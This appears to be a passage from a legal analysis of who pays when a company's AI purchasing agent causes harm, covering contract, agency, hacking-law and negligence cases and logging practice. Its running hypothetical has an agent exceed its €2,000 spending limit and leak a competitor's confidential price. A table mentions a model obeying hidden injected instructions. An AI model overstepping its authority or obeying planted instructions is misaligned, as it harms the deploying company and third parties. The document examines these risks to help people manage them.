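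But perhaps nobody at the supplier looked at the order before it shipped. Singapore's Court of Appeal considered a similar problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), in which a trading program sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate after a fault on a trading platform. The platform reversed the trades the next day. To decide whether the seller had knowingly exploited a mistake, the court examined what the program's author had known and believed. It found no such knowledge and held that the platform had broken its contract. On that approach, the manufacturer would have to show what the people who set up the portal knew and believed, rather than what a sales clerk would have thought of the order. But the trading program followed fixed rules, and the court didn't decide how to treat software that chooses its own actions.

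Ordinary contract law often leads to a similar test. Many legal systems let a party out of a contract it made by mistake if the other side knew of the mistake or should have. The manufacturer is therefore likely to owe the €20,000 unless it can show that the supplier had good reason to doubt the order. A history of small orders would help the manufacturer show this, but two completed payments of €10,000 would weaken its case because they look like confirmation.

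### A limit the supplier could not see

The manufacturer might reply that its agent had no authority to spend more than €2,000. With a human employee, the law distinguishes actual authority, which the company has given, from apparent authority, which outsiders reasonably believe the employee has because of something the company said or did. Suppose the head of purchasing privately tells a clerk not to spend more than €2,000, and the clerk then orders €5,000 of parts from a supplier who has always dealt with that clerk. If the supplier didn't know about the limit, it can normally hold the company to the order, though the company can discipline the clerk.

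This doctrine fits software imperfectly. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, so an AI agent isn't an "agent" in the legal sense. A court could apply apparent authority by analogy, or treat the order as the manufacturer's own. Either way, a limit that exists only in a private registry is weak protection, because the supplier saw a valid login, an account with no spending limit and six earlier orders that the manufacturer had paid for without complaint.

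Those orders would support the supplier's belief that the agent was authorized to order 40 bearings, and perhaps 60, but a reasonable supplier might have to ask about an order ten times the usual size.

The manufacturer can improve its position by telling the supplier about the limit. A line in the customer agreement such as "orders above €2,000 need written confirmation from the head of purchasing" would make it hard for the supplier to claim it thought no confirmation was needed. A signed payment mandate or an entry in a public registry could do the same if the supplier receives or checks it. Businesses may soon have standard wording to start from. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) sets out draft terms for the European Law Institute, which had not approved them as of the May version.

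### Air Canada's chatbot

A company can also become liable for what its software tells people. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. The airline's actual policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, ruled out applications after the trip. Air Canada refused the refund and argued, in effect, that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot said.

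The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia rejected this. It treated the chatbot as part of Air Canada's website and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's answers accurate. It also saw no reason customers should have to check one part of the website against another. Air Canada had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

The ruling is often cited, but it came from a small-claims tribunal whose decisions do not bind other courts. It also concerned a false statement to a consumer, whereas the bearings case concerns an order between businesses, and courts often expect businesses to look after themselves. The ruling is still useful against the argument that owners are not responsible for their software because it is a separate actor. If the spare-parts agent emailed the supplier that the manufacturer would need 400 bearings every month, and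 the supplier bought extra stock as a result, the manufacturer could expect that argument to fail.

### Whether a site may refuse a user's agent

The supplier may prefer not to deal with agents at all. The leading case on this is between Amazon and Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop for its user. According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, the assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. The user's browser, not Perplexity's servers, then communicates with Amazon.

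Before Perplexity released Comet, Amazon told the company that it did not authorise tools like Comet's AI assistant. Perplexity declined to label the assistant's traffic in a way that would let Amazon block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district court temporarily barred the assistant from Amazon's site.

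On 4 August the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* calls this the first ruling by a federal appeals court on whether agents acting for users can legally access online platforms. The hacking law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, which the court took to mean a person. It reasoned that the assistant is a tool, so the user accessed Amazon, not Perplexity. The court was also concerned that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary users to criminal liability for using an AI browser.

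The Ninth Circuit's ruling is narrow. The court wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). It left open whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws, including tort law, which covers civil wrongs other than breach of contract. It added in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Ropes & Gray notes that an agent whose own servers contact the site might be treated differently.

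The Ninth Circuit rejected Amazon's request for a different result on 10 September and left its ruling in place (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*). Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract. The complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers showed (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about conduct by Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By 1 December the judge had dismissed part of the amended suit but allowed the claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal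 Bid*). The court has not yet made a final decision on whether Perplexity is liable.

The Ninth Circuit's ruling doesn't require shops to let agents in, and Amazon has kept blocking them by technical means. In September it blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, and showed Muse's users a notice that unauthorised agents violate the terms they had agreed to. According to Constantin, Amazon objects that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at the launch that Muse can't see passwords.

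The ruling protects the maker of an agent better than the company that uses one. If it is the user who accesses the site, the manufacturer accesses the supplier's portal each time its agent logs in. In his comments on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now pursue the users instead. The supplier in the example could pursue the manufacturer under its terms, which allow only named employees to place orders. Ropes & Gray cites an earlier case in which hiQ, a data company, won an appeal against LinkedIn under the hacking law. A court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ then accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction. Using a dealer's stolen or forgotten login would be riskier, because the hacking law applies most clearly to areas behind a login that the user has no right to enter.

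Goldman sees a drawback in enforcing such terms strictly. People would have to check whether they may visit each website, and site owners tend to claim more control than they need. But a shop that has clearly prohibited agents can reasonably expect the law to support it. For the manufacturer, the simplest solution is to ask the supplier for written permission to use an agent on the supplier's portal.

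### Harm to people who signed nothing

The supplier chose to do business with the manufacturer and could have negotiated its terms. The customer whose machine stood idle and the competitor whose confidential price the agent revealed had no chance to agree terms for dealing with the agent, so they have to rely on general law, usually negligence. To succeed in negligence, they must show that someone owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and caused their loss.

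The idle customer would probably get nothing. In England and most US states, a stranger generally can't recover purely financial losses from someone who was merely careless. The competitor has a better claim, because the law protects confidential business information and the manufacturer may have promised to keep the price secret. A company whose server an agent broke into could base a claim on the damage to its data as well as on the hacking laws. Some of the most common harms from a purchasing agent may therefore leave the victim without a remedy, even when everyone agrees on what happened.

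Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute whether the AI caused the harm, whether the harm was foreseeable and how to divide the fault. The law doesn't make anyone automatically liable, so the competitor would still have to prove its case against the manufacturer.

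Legal scholars disagree mainly about whether a careful company should have to pay for harm its AI causes. Anat Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, compares AI to an employee. An employer is liable for wrongs an employee commits at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Bryan Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, prefers to examine the conduct of the people who build and manage the systems.

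Suppose the manufacturer has tested its agent, restricted its access to data and checked its emails for confidential terms, and the agent still reveals the competitor's price in unusual wording. The manufacturer would pay under Lior's strict liability approach, but under negligence the competitor would probably bear the loss. Strict liability spares the victim from having to investigate a stranger's software, and gives the company a reason to consider whether it needs the agent at all. Critics say it makes careful companies pay as much as careless ones for each accident, which could discourage useful agents. The argument for strict liability seems strongest when the victims are strangers, who can't inspect the agent or negotiate a price for the risk. Arbel and colleagues would make the A-corp itself another possible defendant.

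### Developer, vendor and deploying company

Often several companies contributed to the harm. The spare-parts agent may run on a model from one developer, in a product from an agent vendor, under the manufacturer's instructions. Each of them controls different things:

| Company | What it controls | A failure that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model's training, testing and documentation | The model follows hidden instructions that the developer claimed it would reliably resist |
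| Agent vendor | The product's built-in instructions, connectors and retry rules | The product sends a second order whenever a confirmation is late |
| Deploying company | The task, the access, the limits and the supervision | The agent orders 400 bearings because nobody enforced the €2,000 limit |

Real cases will rarely be this simple. The agent may order 400 bearings because the model misread a badly formatted stock count, the vendor's product had no check on quantities, and the manufacturer never set one. The supplier would normally claim against the manufacturer, the only party it has a contract with, and leave the manufacturer to recover what it can from the others.

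Regulation divides responsibility in a similar way. Mayer Brown says that laws such as the EU AI Act make developers responsible for testing, accuracy and documentation, while deployers must follow the instructions for use and inform the people affected. The heaviest of these duties apply to AI used in fields such as hiring, lending and healthcare, so they would not usually apply to ordinary purchases of machine parts.

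The EU's revised product liability rules treat software as a product and can make its producer pay compensation without proof of fault. They cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. But they compensate individuals, mainly for injuries and damage to private property, so neither the supplier nor the competitor could use them to recover a business loss.

### What contracts can add

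Contracts can fill some of these gaps for the companies that sign them. Mayer Brown advises companies that buy agents to require technical limits, such as sandboxes, transaction caps, rate limits and read-only access by default, along with the right to audit. The firm also recommends requiring logs detailed enough to show what the agent did and whether it stayed within its authority. The manufacturer most needs a contractual right to these logs if the agent runs on the vendor's platform, because otherwise only the vendor has a full record of what went wrong.

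Mayer Brown suggests confirming that the contract treats an unauthorised transaction or disclosure by the agent as a breach. Without that term, the vendor could argue that the software worked as described and the model simply made a poor choice.

Most software contracts also limit how much the vendor pays. Suppose the manufacturer pays €12,000 a year for the agent, and the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees. If the competitor wins €30,000 for the disclosure of its price, the manufacturer has to pay all of it but can recover at most €12,000 from the vendor, even if the vendor caused the whole problem. The manufacturer therefore loses at least €18,000.

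The competitor never agreed to the cap, so the cap can't reduce its claim. For the same reason, a clause that makes the vendor "solely responsible" for the agent's actions doesn't stop an outsider from suing the manufacturer. The clause only helps the manufacturer recover the money from the vendor, if the vendor can afford to pay.

Insurance can cover the remainder, but the manufacturer should check its policy. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. A policy with such an exclusion may not cover harm caused by the company's agent.

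### What governments ask of companies that use agents

Official guidance on agents mostly recommends controls that a careful security team would already choose. Six government cyber security agencies, led by Australia's, issued joint guidance on agentic AI that covers inventories, access and isolation. Its central advice is least privilege, or giving an agent only the access its task needs. For the spare-parts agent, this would mean reducing its granted permissions to the declared ones wherever the manufacturer or the supplier can.

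Singapore published a framework specifically for agentic AI in January 2026. It asks organisations to assess an agent's risks before deployment, taking into account its access to outside systems and whether its actions can be reversed, and then to limit its tools and permissions. It recommends isolated environments for risky work such as running code. The recommendation that most directly concerns outside harm is human approval at important points, including before irreversible actions such as payments and outgoing messages.

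Both documents are voluntary, and neither gives the supplier a right to compensation. They can still matter in court, because a judge deciding what a reasonably careful company would have done may consider what governments recommended at the time. If the manufacturer had ignored advice on approving payments, the supplier's lawyer would probably raise it. Mayer Brown similarly advises companies to watch how audits and testing may reduce their liability under emerging rules.

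### Duties to notify

On 9 October 2026, the day Anthropic published its report on the false police tip, the Trump administration said it was now requiring AI companies to notify affected parties of security incidents involving their models and to address those incidents. The Business Times reports that the statement came from the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House unit that oversees AI development and safety.

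According to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*, a Polish news report, the unit said in the statement that notification and repair were a national security duty and that it expected companies to compensate those they had harmed. It also said that the administration would not tolerate late reports.

The legal basis is much less clear. News reports of the requirement mention no statute, and UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* notes that the coverage doesn't specify any sanctions or how compliance would be monitored. A White House unit generally needs authority from Congress to impose binding duties on private companies. Until the administration identifies such authority, the requirement probably depends on political pressure, which may be effective with companies that want good relations with the government. The requirement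 gives the Philadelphia police no obvious right to sue over a late notice.

The requirement's reach is also uncertain. It addresses AI companies, a term that doesn't usually include a food manufacturer that uses an agent. The phrase "incidents involving their models" could include incidents at customers, but a developer may not know that a customer's agent has overwritten a supplier's delivery address.

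Other laws cover narrower types of incident. California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, normally within 15 days, but it doesn't require them to tell the organisation affected. The EU's data protection law requires a company to notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning of a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The company must also tell the people concerned if the risk to them is high. The EU rules would apply if the spare-parts agent emailed the supplier a list of employees' home addresses. They wouldn't apply if it ordered too many bearings or disclosed a competitor's price, unless the agent also disclosed personal data.

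For the most likely incidents, then, the manufacturer will have a duty to tell its supplier only if their contract creates one. The two companies could agree to report suspected agent errors to each other within one working day. Even without such a term, reporting early is usually in the manufacturer's interest, because the supplier can still cancel an order that hasn't shipped. The registry entry could include a contact at each outside organisation, so that the engineer on duty knows whom to call.

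### Registries and logs as evidence

If the two companies end up in a dispute over the 400 bearings, each will hold part of the evidence:

| Question | Manufacturer's registry | Manufacturer's sandbox and gateway logs | Supplier's records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the manufacturer set a limit? | Yes, with the date | Only if the gateway enforced it | Only if the manufacturer had told the supplier |
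| Did the agent send "400"? | No | If the logs include the content of the request | Shows what the portal received |
| Did the portal ask for confirmation? | No | Perhaps, if the logs include the replies | Yes |
| Did anyone at the supplier find the order odd? | No | No | Perhaps, in emails or notes |
| When did the bearings ship? | No | No | Yes |

A registry entry can help either side. It supports the manufacturer's claim that it never wanted an order of €20,000. It also shows that the manufacturer knew of the risk in March and still gave the agent a payment credential with a limit of €10,000. The supplier's lawyer would ask why the credential's limit differed from the recorded one. An unenforced limit may therefore hurt the manufacturer more than having no limit, at least in a dispute about whether it took reasonable care.

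Logs are more convincing if the manufacturer couldn't have edited them. The manufacturer can send them to a separate store that the agent and its developers can't write to, and record which version of the model and instructions each run used. That record is also useful in a dispute with the vendor, because a change in behaviour the day after an update suggests a different cause from a change that follows a clerk's new instruction.

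The manufacturer's best defence depends mostly on the supplier's evidence. To show that the supplier should have doubted the order, the manufacturer needs to know what the portal displayed, whether a warning appeared and whether an employee saw it. A court can often order the supplier to hand over these records, but only if they still exist. Companies often discover an agent's mistake weeks later, so as soon as the manufacturer suspects an error, it should ask the supplier to preserve the logs before the portal deletes them on schedule.
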